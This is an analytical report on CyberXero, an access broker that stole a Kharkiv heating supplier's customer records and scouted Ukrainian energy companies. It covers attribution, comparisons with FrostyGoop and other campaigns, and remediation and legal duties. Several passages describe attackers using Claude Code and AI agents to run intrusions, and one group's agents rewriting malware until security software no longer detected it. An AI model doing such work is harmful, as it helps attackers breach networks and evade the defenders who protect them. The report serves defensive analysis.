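Attackers can also cause physical damage without targeting a power station. Okunytė (2026), in *Russian hackers claim responsibility for attacks on European refrigeration systems*, reports that attacks claimed by pro-Russian hackers heated freezers to 50°C, and that about 13,000 refrigeration systems were still vulnerable. Such equipment is often less well guarded than a power grid, and the same may be true of a pump in the basement of an apartment block.

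### The Kharkiv heating supplier

CyberXero reached customer records when it stole data from the Kharkiv supplier. A flaw in the customer website could explain the whole theft, so the theft is not evidence that CyberXero could control boilers or pumps.

The stolen login entries could help show how far the intruder got. If they record customers checking their bills, they fit a break-in through the website. Logins by employees connecting from home would be more worrying, because they would show that CyberXero had reached a system staff use to enter the company's network. The supplier should be able to tell which they are from a few lines of the file.

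Heat meters may also connect the billing system to equipment in basements, because many heating companies read the meters in apartment buildings remotely and pass the figures to the billing system. A safe design lets data travel only from the meters to the billing system. The Kharkiv supplier's setup is not publicly known.

An attack on office computers can also disrupt supply indirectly. In May 2021 the American company Colonial Pipeline shut its fuel pipeline for several days after ransomware hit its office systems, although there was no sign that the attackers had reached the pipeline's controls. After a similar attack, a heating company could probably keep its pumps running, but it might lose the records its dispatchers use to send repair crews to the right building. A ransomware gang would have reason to expect payment in January, when heating repairs are urgent.

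Physical attacks threaten Kharkiv's heat supply far more than a stolen customer list does. Гнатюк and Токар (2026), in *Усі ТЕЦ і ТЕС на Харківщині пошкоджені*, reported on 10 November that Russian attacks had damaged every thermal power plant and every combined heat and power plant in the region. A damaged system also has less spare capacity, so a cyberattack that a healthy network could recover from in a few hours might leave people without heat for longer.

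### FrostyGoop in Lviv

Hackers have already cut off heating in Ukraine. In January 2024, they used malware called FrostyGoop to cut heat to about 600 apartment buildings in the western city of Lviv. Dragos, an American industrial cybersecurity company, investigated the attack and wrote that repairs took almost two days, in freezing weather.

WIRED's article *How Russia-Linked Malware Cut Heat to 600 Ukrainian Buildings in Deep Winter* (2024) relays Dragos's account of the attack. The hackers got in through a vulnerable MikroTik router in April 2023, then set up their own private connection into the network. Nine months later they used the FrostyGoop malware to change the temperature outputs of ENCO controllers, which monitor and regulate heating equipment. This stopped the flow of hot water.

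The malware communicated with the controllers over Modbus, a protocol that industrial devices have used since the late 1970s. Standard Modbus has no passwords, so a controller generally carries out commands from any machine that can reach it. Dragos also found that the Lviv company had not properly separated its router, servers and heating controllers from one another. The intruders therefore faced few of the barriers described above.

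The Lviv case makes CyberXero's activity look more dangerous in one respect. The attack began with an ordinary break-in through a router with a security flaw, the kind of work an access broker does. Without knowing or caring what the router was connected to, a broker could have sold that access to the people who later turned off the heating.

What came next is less like anything known about CyberXero. The tools in its exposed directory are for taking over ordinary computers, and neither The Hacker News nor Дунаев mentions software for industrial controllers. Lacking such software is less of an obstacle than it was in 2024, because a coding agent can help write a program that sends Modbus commands. The agent would have more difficulty providing a route to the controllers or reliably explaining what each one does in a particular building.

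The Lviv hackers took nine months to get from entry to outage, so a quiet autumn in 2026 would not rule out a later outage. If a buyer had obtained access from CyberXero in July 2026 and worked at the same pace, the heating would fail in about April 2027. The delay also gives defenders time, because an intruder who stays in a network for months has to keep connecting to it, and someone could notice any of those connections.

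### The attack on DTEK's website in Kyiv

The attack on the website of DTEK, Kyiv's electricity distributor, which came to light on 2 December 2026, is at the other end of the range. The site went offline after the hackers replaced its homepage. Antoniuk found no indication that they had affected electricity distribution. Industrial Cyber Brief's *Hackers deface DTEK website in Kyiv during power cuts* (2026) likewise describes an attack on the company's public website and office systems, and notes that the press report it relies on doesn't mention control systems. DTEK had not released technical details.

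The attack still did some harm because residents use the site to look up the outage schedule for their address, check when power should return, and report faults. Some homes in Kyiv had only two to three hours of electricity that Wednesday, following a large Russian attack the day before. People with so little power need to know when it will come on so they can cook, charge a phone or run medical equipment. DTEK directed customers to its chatbot, the city's Kyiv Digital app and the services of the electricity supplier Yasno, so people who knew about these could still get much of the information.

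False information could do more damage than missing information. In November, Antoniuk also reports, hackers broke into Ukraine's Air Alert app, which warns of incoming missiles and drones, and sent fake notices of radiation, chemical threats and street fighting in Kyiv. The developers had to turn off notifications and suspend the service for a time. Hackers could also post a false notice on a heating company's website saying that a district would have no heat for a week, and some families might leave warm flats because of it.

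There is no public evidence that CyberXero was involved in the attack on DTEK's website, even if DTEK is one of the companies it scouted. But the attack involved a level of access comparable to what CyberXero has already obtained on hundreds of WordPress sites, where it controls the administration panel and could replace the homepage. Such access is the simplest product a broker sells, and it could cause real but limited disruption at a utility that publishes outage schedules on its website.

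### What the scouting is worth to a buyer

Reconnaissance saves a buyer time but does not give access to a company's network. A ransomware gang would pay much more for a working login than for a list of the company's internet-facing machines, because it could compile a similar list itself. The list also goes out of date as the company updates software and replaces equipment.

An up-to-date list of the devices each company uses could suddenly become valuable if someone published a new flaw in a widely used remote-access device. An attacker with the list would know which of the seven companies used that device without having to search, and could try to break in before they installed the fix. This advantage might last only hours or days, but that is long enough for an automated attack.

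The scouting is least useful to a buyer who wants to cause a blackout. Scouting a grid operator from outside seldom reveals how its control network is laid out, and the buyer would still need months of work inside a company that expects to be attacked. Access to the Kharkiv heating supplier may be a better purchase than the scouting of all seven companies, because CyberXero has already broken into the supplier. If the supplier has not found and closed the way in, a buyer could start from there. Intruders in Ukraine have returned to systems they had broken into before, and a company that has removed one malicious file may have missed another.

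### Findings that would raise the danger

SOCRadar may already be able to tell from the files it found how far CyberXero got with the seven energy companies. The files include access tokens, which can work like passwords. If any of the tokens belonged to one of the companies, CyberXero had gone beyond scouting or was about to. A working employee login for a remote-access device would be just as serious, especially if the device led to a control network.

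The AI session logs could show what CyberXero was looking for. Questions about customer databases and payment pages would fit a thief who wanted data to sell. Questions about pump controllers, or scans for devices that respond to Modbus commands, would suggest an interest in the equipment. Network diagrams, lists of controllers or engineers' manuals among the stolen files would suggest the same. None of this would prove that CyberXero could cause an outage, but the scan results and files would give a buyer much of what the Lviv hackers had months to learn.

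The worst discovery at the utilities would be a private connection from inside the network to an unknown server, like the one in Lviv. An offer on a criminal forum to sell access to a Ukrainian energy company would also be a bad sign, but sellers exaggerate, and the "access" may be only a password for the company's website. The company would need to find out which machine the seller could reach and whether that machine had any route to the boilers, pumps or switches.

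## Whether this was crime or part of Russia's cyber campaign

CyberXero was most likely a criminal working for money, as SOCRadar concluded, and no public evidence shows that the Russian state ordered the theft. It is much harder to judge whether the state has bought the data or the access, because SOCRadar's conclusion is about CyberXero's motive, and a criminal working for money could still sell to the state, directly or through a middleman.

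The Hacker News reports SOCRadar's assessment without a confidence level, such as "moderate" or "high", which security companies often include to distinguish firm findings from good guesses. The article gives some evidence of a financial motive, including the search for payment data and the "monetization infrastructure" in CyberXero's network, but it does not explain what that infrastructure did. A cryptocurrency wallet that had received payments would be much better evidence than a server for sales that may never have happened.

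### What the main clues can show

SOCRadar describes CyberXero as Russian-speaking, but that alone does not show whether Russian intelligence or ordinary criminals were responsible. Criminals of many nationalities do business in Russian, and many people in Kharkiv itself grew up speaking it.

An operator's working hours might offer slight evidence of whether they work for the state. CloudSEK, a security company, found that another Russian-speaking access broker was mostly active in the evening, Moscow time. Those hours fit someone with a day job slightly better than an intelligence officer, although intelligence officers also work late. The Hacker News does not report CyberXero's working hours.

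The search for payment data is the best evidence that CyberXero wanted money, since an intelligence service has little use for stolen cards. Ordinary criminals were carrying out similar attacks in the same months. The card thief InternetUA reported on also used AI agents, attacking up to 100 companies between 10 and 15 September 2026 and getting into at least 27.

However, a criminal who steals cards can also take orders from a government. In March 2017, US prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, with directing criminal hackers who broke into Yahoo. According to the indictment, one of the hackers also searched Yahoo users' email for credit card and gift card numbers to enrich himself.

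The break-ins in Poland and China make a political motive for the worldwide campaign less likely. Russian intelligence has good reason to hack organizations in Poland, a main route for Western military aid to Ukraine, but China is Russia's most important partner. A program that scans the internet for flawed WordPress sites would find victims in both countries. This is only weak evidence of crime, because Russia may spy on China too. The Hacker News also does not describe the victims, and a Polish railway company would be a more likely target for Russian intelligence than a Polish shoe shop.

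The hand-picked list of Ukrainian energy companies is the hardest evidence to explain as ordinary crime. A thief after money has easier targets than a national grid operator in wartime, and CyberXero's automated campaign was already finding hundreds of them. A criminal might still choose energy companies because they hold large customer databases and because a broker can charge more for access to an important company. But the buyer most likely to pay extra for access to Ukraine's grid is the Russian state. The list may mean that CyberXero hoped for such a buyer, but it is not evidence that one existed.

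CyberXero could also have chosen these companies out of loyalty to Russia, without orders or a buyer. Recorded Future (2023), an American company that tracks cyber threats, reports that forum administrators and criminals in the Russian underground declared their allegiances almost immediately after the invasion of February 2022.

### Crime for profit

The simplest explanation is that CyberXero ran two lines of business, an automated campaign that produced cheap access in bulk and a manual one that aimed at fewer, more valuable thefts. A market for stolen Ukrainian data and access already existed. Recorded Future found that after the invasion, opportunists were selling information leaked from Ukrainian, Russian and Belarusian organizations, as well as unauthorized access to them.

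The Kharkiv file fits this trade well, because telephone fraudsters have an obvious use for half a million names and addresses. That use is enough to explain the theft without government involvement.

CyberXero's use of Claude Code does not help identify a sponsor, because both criminals and spies have used Claude. In August 2025, Anthropic described an extortionist who used Claude Code to break into networks and steal health records, financial data and government credentials. Some of the ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

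The main weakness of this explanation is that researchers had seen no sale by 13 October. That would be expected if a broker were still looking for a buyer, but also if someone were collecting the data for a single client and had no need to advertise.

### A criminal with the Russian state as a customer

The broker CloudSEK investigated is the closest known parallel to CyberXero. He too left a directory open on a server, and its files recorded his work from mid-2025 into late 2026. He broke into networks in more than a dozen countries and went no further in each once he had access worth selling. In January 2026 he forged a login ticket, valid for ten years, for the network of Martec Marine, an Italian supplier of safety systems for naval ships. The ransomware gang Tengu listed the company as a victim the following month. Other gangs claimed some of his other victims within weeks of his break-ins,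 which suggests he supplied several customers.

The same broker also collected material on Ukraine. He took source code from defense and aerospace organizations, studied energy and telecommunications companies, and saved hundreds of images from internet-connected cameras. In July 2026 the Dutch intelligence services warned that Russian state hackers were breaking into such cameras, partly to locate and target Ukrainian troops and equipment.

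CloudSEK has high confidence that this operator is a Russian-speaking access broker, and moderate-to-high confidence that his work on Ukraine was intelligence collection connected to a state. In the summary of its findings, CloudSEK calls a criminal contractor selling to state buyers the best explanation, but in its closing assessment it says the files cannot show whether he worked under orders, under contract or by selling what he had already collected. The closing assessment is safer to rely on, because CloudSEK does not describe a payment or a message from a Russian official.

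CyberXero's scouting of energy companies resembles this broker's work, but the theft in Kharkiv does not. Few ordinary criminals would pay for pictures of a Ukrainian defense plant, so those pictures are fairly good evidence of a state customer. Fraudsters as well as spies would buy heating customers' addresses. If SOCRadar's files contain material that only an army or an intelligence service would want, the case for a state customer is much stronger.

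In November 2025, The Hacker News reported a case in which SocGholish, a commercial access broker, seems to have served Russian military intelligence, the GRU. SocGholish infects computers through fake browser updates, and its known customers include the LockBit ransomware gang. The security company Arctic Wolf found SocGholish delivering a malicious program called RomCom to an organization that had once worked for a city with close ties to Ukraine. Arctic Wolf attributed the activity to the GRU's Unit 29155 with medium-to-high confidence.

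If a Russian service did buy from CyberXero, it might want the hacked WordPress sites as much as the energy list, because an intruder who controls an ordinary website can use it to infect visitors, including the few the service wants to target. There is no evidence that anyone has used these sites this way.

Russian services can also buy stolen passwords without hiring a hacker. LAUNDRY BEAR, the subject of an Australian Cyber Security Centre advisory, is a group with Russian state support that has been stealing email from Western governments and companies. Microsoft, which calls the group Void Blizzard, wrote in May 2025 that the group often gets in with stolen login details, which it probably buys on criminal marketplaces. A seller on such a marketplace may never learn who the buyer was. CyberXero could have sold to Russian intelligence in this way and still be the profit-seeking criminal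 SOCRadar describes.

Pro-Russian activists use some of the same forums as criminals. The Odessa Journal reports that a group called IT Army of Russia uses a cybercrime forum, leaks stolen databases and looks for insiders with access to Ukraine's critical infrastructure. Such a group could obtain the Kharkiv file and pass it to the Russian state without any official paying for it.

Some groups have mixed crime and spying for years, so evidence that a group steals money does not rule out espionage. Intrinsec's *From espionage to PsyOps* (2025) describes two Russia-aligned groups, UAC-0050 and UAC-0006, that sent malicious emails for both money and espionage in January and February 2025. Their targets included government bodies and companies in defense, energy and gas. UAC-0050 also sent the fake DTEK Energo emails that CERT-UA warned about, according to Компьютерное Обозрение.

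One reason not to make too much of these cases is that Russian services have their own sources of access to Ukrainian networks. TJS Security Command Center's *Russian APT Division of Labor* (2026) summarizes ESET research on two FSB-linked groups, Gamaredon and Turla. Between February and June 2025, Gamaredon broke into Ukrainian military and government organizations and then handed the access to Turla. A service that can get access this way has less need of a criminal, especially one who leaves his working files exposed on the internet.

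A broker's ability to sell to a state is not evidence of a sale. Recorded Future (2026) considers data theft and financial gain the likely aims of GrayCharlie, another group that breaks into WordPress sites, and calls the possibility that the group sells or transfers access "theoretical, but unsubstantiated". There is better evidence that CyberXero intended to sell access, but not that it sold any to Russian intelligence.

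### How CyberXero differs from known state operations

If a Russian service directed the theft, it probably had a specific purpose. The spying campaigns of 2025 and 2026 had fairly clear aims, and most had little to do with customer lists.

The best comparison is the group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and associates with Midnight Blizzard, because it also relied on Claude. The Insider reports that Midnight Blizzard is linked to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Kitson (2026), in *Russian hackers used Claude AI to automate cyberattacks on Europe and Ukraine*, lists intelligence services, military bodies, defense contractors and diplomatic missions among the group's more than 20 targets, and dates the attacks to between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's whole report covers the same period, so the group's campaign may have been shorter.

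GTG-20006 automated nearly every stage of its intrusions. InternetUA writes that when security software detected one of the group's malicious programs, AI agents changed the code, rebuilt the program and reinstalled it until the software no longer detected it. CyberXero's 51 agents also covered many stages of an intrusion, so the choice of what to steal, rather than the degree of automation, distinguishes the spies from the criminal. GTG-20006 copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components.

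ESET has described two other groups that spy on Ukraine. It believes that UAC-0099, whose MatchBoil program reached an energy-sector company in June 2026, probably works in Russia's interests. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Russia-linked cyber spies target Ukraine's war crimes investigations, military aid routes* that ESET has seen MatchBoil infections only in Ukraine. The other group, Gorbag, has been active since at least February 2025. Antoniuk reports that about a quarter of its known targets are courts and law enforcement bodies, and another quarter are local governments, mostly city councils near the front.

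| Operation | Targets | Method | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberXero | Ukrainian utilities; WordPress sites and online shops worldwide | Published website flaws, and break-ins by hand | Selling data and access |
| GTG-20006 | Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic bodies; drone makers; European organizations | Deceptive emails and malware that AI agents rewrote to avoid detection | Intelligence and military technology |
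| UAC-0099 | Ukrainian transport, manufacturing and energy companies | Links in deceptive emails that install MatchBoil | Spying from inside company networks |
| Gorbag | Courts, police, city councils, defense bodies and routes for military aid | Simple malware that steals documents and passwords, followed by removal of the traces | Following war crimes cases, strike damage and military supplies |

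UAC-0099 and CyberXero overlap most in their targets, since both were interested in Ukrainian energy companies during the summer of 2026. Their methods have little in common. UAC-0099 has been developing its own malware since at least July 2024, while CyberXero relied on tools that many other attackers use. This difference is only modest evidence against a link, because a state can easily hide its role by giving a contractor ordinary tools.

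Gorbag is a better argument for the state's interest in Kharkiv. ESET thinks it gathers information on the damage from Russian strikes, and a heating supplier in a bombed city must know which buildings have lost heat. An intelligence officer assessing the damage would look for repair orders, fault reports and maps of the pipes. The published description of the Kharkiv theft mentions only customer records and login entries, which would help someone find a person but reveal little about strike damage.

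The theft is also a poor match for a planned attack on the energy supply. The Odessa Journal reports that, according to CERT-UA, operations against the energy sector can take six to eight months, and hackers have mainly gone through suppliers of specialized software. SOCRadar published its findings about three months after CyberXero's first known activity. An operation at an early stage could look much like the scouting SOCRadar found, so the short period does not rule out that the state directed the theft, but supporters of that explanation need evidence beyond the list of targets.

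### The theft among Ukraine's other cyber incidents

CERT-UA counted 3,137 cyber incidents in the first half of 2026, about 17 a day and 8 percent more than in the previous half-year. The CyberXero theft is probably not in that total, because the actor's first known activity was in July. Counting each of the four robbed organizations as a separate incident would add about 0.13 percent to a half-year total of that size.

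The number of incidents is a poor measure of their seriousness, because an infected office computer may count the same as the theft of the Kharkiv subscriber file. The Kharkiv theft was probably among the larger incidents by number of people affected, but it did not stop a public service. A much more disruptive attack on Ukraine's state registers in December 2024 cut off digital access to about 60 databases overseen by the Ministry of Justice and left property and identity records inaccessible for days. A group called XakNet claimed the attack and said it had erased the records, including the backups. LevelBlue, an American security company, writes that XakNet has connections to GRU hackers.

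CyberXero fits a change in which intruders in Ukraine began putting more effort into keeping their access. A half-year report by SSSCIP describes many earlier incidents as "Steal & Go", in which attackers quickly took what they wanted and left themselves no way back in. An access broker also has a commercial reason to keep access, since access that disappears after the theft cannot be sold, so an intruder who stays in a Ukrainian network is not necessarily a spy.

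CERT-UA's total also does not show whether the theft was part of Russia's war effort, because the agency tracks groups that steal money as well as groups that spy.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Tracing a sale would reveal the most about who bought the data. Investigators could look for an offer on a criminal forum, then follow the cryptocurrency payment to the buyer. A sale to a fraud call center would be strong evidence that CyberXero stole the data for profit, but CyberXero could also have sold the same file to a Russian intelligence service. A payment from a Russian intelligence officer would prove that the state bought the data. It would prove that the state directed the theft only if the officer had asked for the data beforehand.

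The origin of the energy list could therefore matter more than the money. If CyberXero put it together by searching the internet, the AI session logs may contain those searches. If someone else sent the finished list with instructions, CyberXero was probably working for a client. SOCRadar may already have files that show which happened.

Shared infrastructure would help establish a link if it were distinctive enough. TrendAI's *Earth Sirrush* links four years of Russia-aligned spying campaigns through shared code, reused files and server patterns. A malicious program found only at CyberXero and a known GRU group would be strong evidence of a connection. The use of Cobalt Strike by both would be negligible evidence, as would servers rented from the same company, because criminals and spies can use the same host.

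This kind of comparison could also show whether CyberXero is the broker CloudSEK investigated. CloudSEK and The Hacker News published different main server addresses, but both operators used several machines, so one person could have rented both servers. A shared password, encryption key or unusual piece of code would be more informative than the addresses.

Timing is weaker evidence, even when it looks striking. GreyNoise, which monitors attacks across the internet, describes a nine-day surge in attempts to break into Hikvision cameras in *Spike in attacks targeting digital video recorders in Ukraine*. The surge began on 21 September, during Russian strikes, after months of almost no activity. Nearly all the attempts came from four internet addresses. But GreyNoise says it cannot tell whether the surge and the strikes were linked. If a missile hit a heating plant in Kharkiv the week after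 CyberXero stole the supplier's data, that would be even weaker evidence, because Russia has attacked the city throughout the war.

An indictment could combine evidence that prosecutors can obtain but a security company usually cannot, such as emails, payment records and the names of people who rented servers. In the Yahoo case, prosecutors named both the hackers and the FSB officers they accused of giving the orders. But an indictment is still an accusation, and Russia does not extradite its citizens. Only one of the four men charged over Yahoo came before an American court. He lived in Canada and pleaded guilty.

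## What the victims and Ukrainian authorities should do and have done

The hacked organizations can shut CyberXero out without knowing who it is or whether it sold anything to the Russian state. Little public information shows whether they have done so. Дунаев found no comment from the victims or Ukraine's cyber agencies as of 13 October 2026, and news searches on 6 December found none since. Those searches did not cover the companies' and agencies' own websites, which may carry notices. A company can also do most of the necessary work without announcing it.

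| Step | What the organization has to do | Public record by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the intrusion | Compare the stolen file with its own database and logs | SOCRadar found the files; no victim had confirmed the theft by 13 October |
| Preserve evidence | Copy disks, memory and logs before cleaning anything | SOCRadar has studied the intruder's files; nothing is known about the victims' own logs |
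| Close the entry point | Fix the flaw or block the stolen login | Known for the WordPress campaign, but not for the heating supplier |
| Remove hidden access | Find web shells, extra accounts and remote-control programs | 32 web shells in one worldwide run, none publicly tied to a Ukrainian victim |
| Replace credentials | Change passwords and access tokens | The exposed directory held tokens, but their owners are not public |
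| Report | Inform CERT-UA and investigators | No report is public, though such reports are usually confidential |
| Notify residents | Tell customers what the thief took | No notice found |
| Change customer checks | Stop treating an account number as proof of identity | No announcement found |

### Confirming the theft and keeping the evidence

The heating supplier could probably confirm the theft in an afternoon by asking SOCRadar for a few dozen stolen entries and looking them up in its own database. The full file would also help date the theft. If it includes a customer who opened an account on 3 September but nobody who joined on or after 5 September, CyberXero probably copied the database between those dates.

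Staff could then concentrate on the server logs for those few days. They could also search the logs for the internet address of CyberXero's exposed server, which The Hacker News published. A match would be strong evidence of contact with the intruder, but the lack of one would mean little because CyberXero had at least eight machines and may have worked through others.

Delay makes this harder because many systems overwrite old logs. A company that keeps logs for 90 days could see back to 8 July if it started looking on 6 October, when SOCRadar published its report. If it waited until 6 December, it could see back only to 7 September and might have lost all trace of the break-in.

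The company should copy a server's disk and, if possible, its memory before cleaning the server. Some malicious programs exist only in memory and disappear when the machine restarts. In Kharkiv, a power cut could destroy that evidence before anyone examines it.

Taking the customer website offline during this work would be a sensible precaution. Residents couldn't check their bills there, but they could still pay at a bank, and the pumps can run without the website. The company should be slower to disconnect anything in its control network in winter, because a hurried mistake there could cut off the heat.

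### Why patching does not remove an intruder

A patch fixes the flaw that let an intruder in, but it doesn't remove what the intruder has already added. A web shell, for example, can keep working after the owner has installed every update.

CyberXero placed its 32 web shells in just over a minute. A site owner who installed the fix for the wp2shell flaws an hour later would have patched the website but left the intruder in control of it.

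Deleting the web shell may not be enough either, because the intruder may have created an administrator account during the break-in. Suppose the owner of a small online shop installs the patch and deletes the shell. The next day the intruder logs in through an account he had named "support" and uploads another shell. The owner may think the patch failed, although the intruder no longer needed the flaw.

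Organizations in Ukraine have particular reason to expect attackers to return. In its report on the second half of 2025, SSSCIP describes attackers testing whether their old access, and the flaws and passwords they used before, still work.

The safest remedy is to rebuild the server with fresh software, patch it before connecting it to the internet, and restore only the data. Restoring a complete backup is quicker, but one made after the break-in may contain the web shell, which is another reason to establish when the intruder got in.

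The company should change passwords after cleaning its systems, so that the intruder cannot capture the new ones too. It has to replace staff passwords, the password its website uses to reach the billing database, and any tokens that let one program use another. It also needs to end all open sessions, since a new password does not always log out someone who is already logged in.

The heating supplier can fix one weakness before it finds the intruder. If its staff accept a name, address and account number as proof of identity, they should stop. When someone asks to change the email address on an account, staff could call the phone number already on file, since a thief might know the number but would not usually have the phone. They would have to check that nobody had changed the number since the theft, and customers with no number on file would need to visit an office. These requests are much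 rarer than questions about a bill, so the extra work should be manageable.

### Which body does what

A hacked Ukrainian utility may have to deal with five public bodies.

| Body | Part in a case like this |
|---|---|
| CERT-UA | Helps victims find and remove an intruder, and warns other organizations |
| SSSCIP | Sets requirements for cyber defense; CERT-UA works under it |
| Cyberpolice | Investigates the break-in, the sale of data and any fraud |
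| Security Service | Investigates spying and attacks that threaten the state or critical infrastructure |
| Parliamentary human rights commissioner | Checks whether the company protected personal data lawfully |

Дунаев advises organizations that suspect a break-in to contact CERT-UA. CyberXero's case also concerns the Cyberpolice and the Security Service, because the intruder appears to be an ordinary criminal but studied companies that keep the country supplied with power. A resident's complaint about a fraudulent call might reach only the police, while the Security Service might be the first to hear that someone is offering access to an energy company. Neither agency could connect the two reports without the other's information.

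SSSCIP also runs a State Cyber Protection Centre, which continuously analyzes suspicious activity in the networks of state bodies, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Державний центр кіберзахисту в першому півріччі опрацював 248 кіберінцидентів* (2026). A heating company is not a state body, so it probably has to detect an intruder itself or hear about one from an outsider such as SOCRadar.

A utility with no security staff of its own can also hire specialists. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Держспецзв'язку встановила правила для сервісів реагування на кіберінциденти* (2026) reports that SSSCIP approved requirements for companies' incident-response services in July 2026. These requirements may help the utility choose a competent firm.

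Victims should be careful how they send the technical details. Харків Новини Онлайн's *Російські хакери зламали сотні поштових скриньок українських прокурорів і слідчих* reports that hackers linked to Russia got into more than 170 email accounts belonging to Ukrainian prosecutors and investigators. Hackers could therefore read an ordinary email explaining how to enter a heating company's network. Sending an encrypted file and giving the password by phone would be safer.

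The duty to report an incident to the state depends partly on the kind of system affected. Ukraine's 2017 cybersecurity law, as passed, required the owners and managers of critical infrastructure to inform CERT-UA of incidents immediately, but set no deadline in hours. Law 4336, passed in 2025, changed the rules for protecting state information resources and critical information infrastructure. SSSCIP welcomed the changes, which strengthen its own role, in its report on the first half of that year.

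Critical information infrastructure is a narrower category than critical infrastructure. Under the 2017 definition, a computer system qualified only if a cyberattack on it would directly affect the company's ability to keep operating. The controls for a heating company's pumps would clearly qualify, but its customer website might not, because the company can supply heat without it.

The Kharkiv supplier's lawyers would therefore have to check how the state classifies the company and the hacked system, and what deadline the amended law sets. They would gain little by waiting for the answers before calling CERT-UA. Even if the law does not require a report, making one could help, because the agency may know of other companies with the same flaw.

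### Whether residents must be told

Ukrainian law does not appear to require the heating supplier to tell its customers about the theft. The main law on personal data, from 2010, treats the supplier as the data "holder", the party that decides why and how to process people's data. Юрінком Інтер's *Закон України «Про захист персональних даних»* (2026) reproduces the law as in force on 7 July 2026, and none of the law's 30 article titles mentions a leak or a breach.

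The closest provision is Article 21, which gives a holder ten working days to tell people about certain things done with their data, including some transfers to third parties. But the law defines a third party as someone to whom the holder, or a contractor working for it, transfers the data. A thief who copies a database does not fit that definition, so the deadline does not seem to apply.

The holder does have to protect the data from unlawful access. Under Article 188-39 of the Code of Administrative Offences, as it stood in 2025, an official could be fined up to 17,000 hryvnias, or about $380, if a failure to follow the data protection rules led to unlawful access. In the heating supplier's case, the maximum fine would be about three kopecks per stolen subscriber record. The maximum doubled for a repeat offense within a year.

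Those fines are for poor data protection. There appears to be no separate penalty for failing to tell residents, and a company may be legally safer if it keeps quiet, because an announcement could prompt an inspection.

Companies that CyberXero broke into in Poland and the Netherlands face much stricter rules. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization usually has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to inform its regulator. The organization must also tell the people affected without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

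If the same rules applied in Kharkiv, and the heating supplier had first learned of the theft on 6 October, it would have had to tell the regulator by 9 October. It would have struggled to argue that the risk to residents was low, because the stolen file links names to home addresses in a city that Russia regularly attacks.

### The regulator and the planned replacement

Residents' best legal route to an answer is probably the human rights commissioner, Dmytro Lubinets, whose office also supervises data protection. ZMINA's *Ukraine to establish new personal data protection agency* (2026) reports that the commissioner can carry out planned and unannounced inspections. So he does not have to wait for the heating supplier to report itself. The 2010 law also lets him order a data holder to correct violations, and he could try to use that power to make the company warn its customers.

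Residents can complain to his office themselves. A column by Lubinets on the news site LB.ua explains what to do after a leak and how to complain, including for displaced people and soldiers' families. Both groups are probably well represented among Kharkiv's heating customers.

A large number of complaints could overwhelm the office. In 2025 it received 2,254 complaints about alleged privacy violations, according to ZMINA. If one in a hundred of the heating supplier's subscriber records led to a complaint, the office would receive about 5,600, two and a half times as many. Yulia Derkachenko, the commissioner's representative for information rights, told a conference in May 2026 that supervising data protection was not a natural role for the commissioner.

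Draft law 8153 is meant to replace the 2010 law and bring Ukraine closer to the GDPR. Members of parliament registered it on 25 October 2022, and the Council of Europe produced a legal opinion on it, *Правовий висновок на проєкт Закону України «Про захист персональних даних»*, in April 2023. On 3 December 2025, parliament's human rights committee was still arranging how to prepare the draft for its second reading (Комітет Верховної Ради України з питань прав людини, 2025). By June 2026, a working group had not held its first meeting on the revised text, according to ZMINA. Human rights groups have put the draft first on a ZMINA list of ten bills they want parliament to revise and adopt.

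A second bill, number 6177, would create an independent commission to take over supervision from the human rights commissioner. Under the government's plan for joining the European Union, the commission would start work by the end of 2026. That looks unlikely, given how much remained to be done in June. Even if parliament passed both bills immediately, a new duty to notify residents would probably not apply to a theft the company already knew about.

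Parliament has acted faster against the people who use stolen data. In September 2026 it passed bill 10190, which makes it a crime to collect, store or use personal data to take other people's property (Смородська, 2026, *За збір чужих банківських даних через "кол-центри" загрожує в'язниця*). *Рада посилила відповідальність за шахрайські кол-центри* (УНН, 2026) reports that 313 deputies voted for it.

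Once the law is in force, police could act against a call center that had bought the Kharkiv file, even if it had not yet cheated anyone. They would have to prove what the buyers meant to do with the data, but a script for calls about heating debts would be strong evidence. The law would be less useful against CyberXero itself, because new criminal offenses do not normally apply to earlier acts. However, an intruder who still held the file might be committing a new offense.

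### What the authorities have said

CERT-UA continued to publish warnings about other hackers after SOCRadar's report appeared. In mid-October, it warned that a group called UAC-0173 was trying to gain hidden access to the computers of people who work with state registers to change official data. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Хакери атакують фахівців із доступом до державних реєстрів* (2026) reported the warning. Around the beginning of November, the agency warned about fake emails from DTEK Energo, which Компьютерное Обозрение also reported.

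CERT-UA was therefore willing to discuss current attacks in public, so its apparent silence about CyberXero needs another explanation. Investigators may have asked it to say nothing while they followed the intruder. It may have contacted the victims privately and thought that SOCRadar had already given everyone else enough information. Or it may have done very little. No public evidence favors one of these explanations over the others.

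The coverage found by 6 December does not show whether SOCRadar warned the four organizations before it published. A private warning would have been the obvious first step, because the company had found both the stolen data and signs that the operation was continuing. SOCRadar withheld the victims' names, which suggests that it was thinking about their safety but is poor evidence that it warned them.

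Anthropic may also have had information to pass on. It says it has shared intelligence about misuse with authorities, but it is not publicly known whether it did so in this case. If it had noticed the intrusions as they happened, it could have alerted Ukrainian agencies before SOCRadar found the open directory.

SOCRadar, CERT-UA and the heating supplier could clear up much of this without revealing anything useful to an attacker. SOCRadar could give the date it first contacted the victims. CERT-UA could confirm that it was working with them. The supplier could say that it knew about the report and was checking it, even if it was not ready to confirm a theft.

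### Warning residents in wartime

The strongest argument for telling residents quickly is that a warning makes the stolen data less useful, which later repairs to the company's servers cannot do. People who have read that thieves have their account number may be suspicious of a caller who recites it. One notice could have this effect in hundreds of thousands of homes, and it works best if it arrives before the first calls.

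The best argument for delaying a public notice is that CyberXero may still have access to the company's systems. He would learn from the notice that the company was about to lock him out, and he might sell his access or damage the systems before it did.

In mid-November, Kharkiv was still restoring heat to homes after Russian strikes on two of its combined heat and power plants, as Гнатюк (2026) reports in *У Харкові відновлюють теплопостачання після ударів по ТЕЦ-5 і ТЕЦ-3*. Ransomware in the office that sends out repair crews would have made that work harder.

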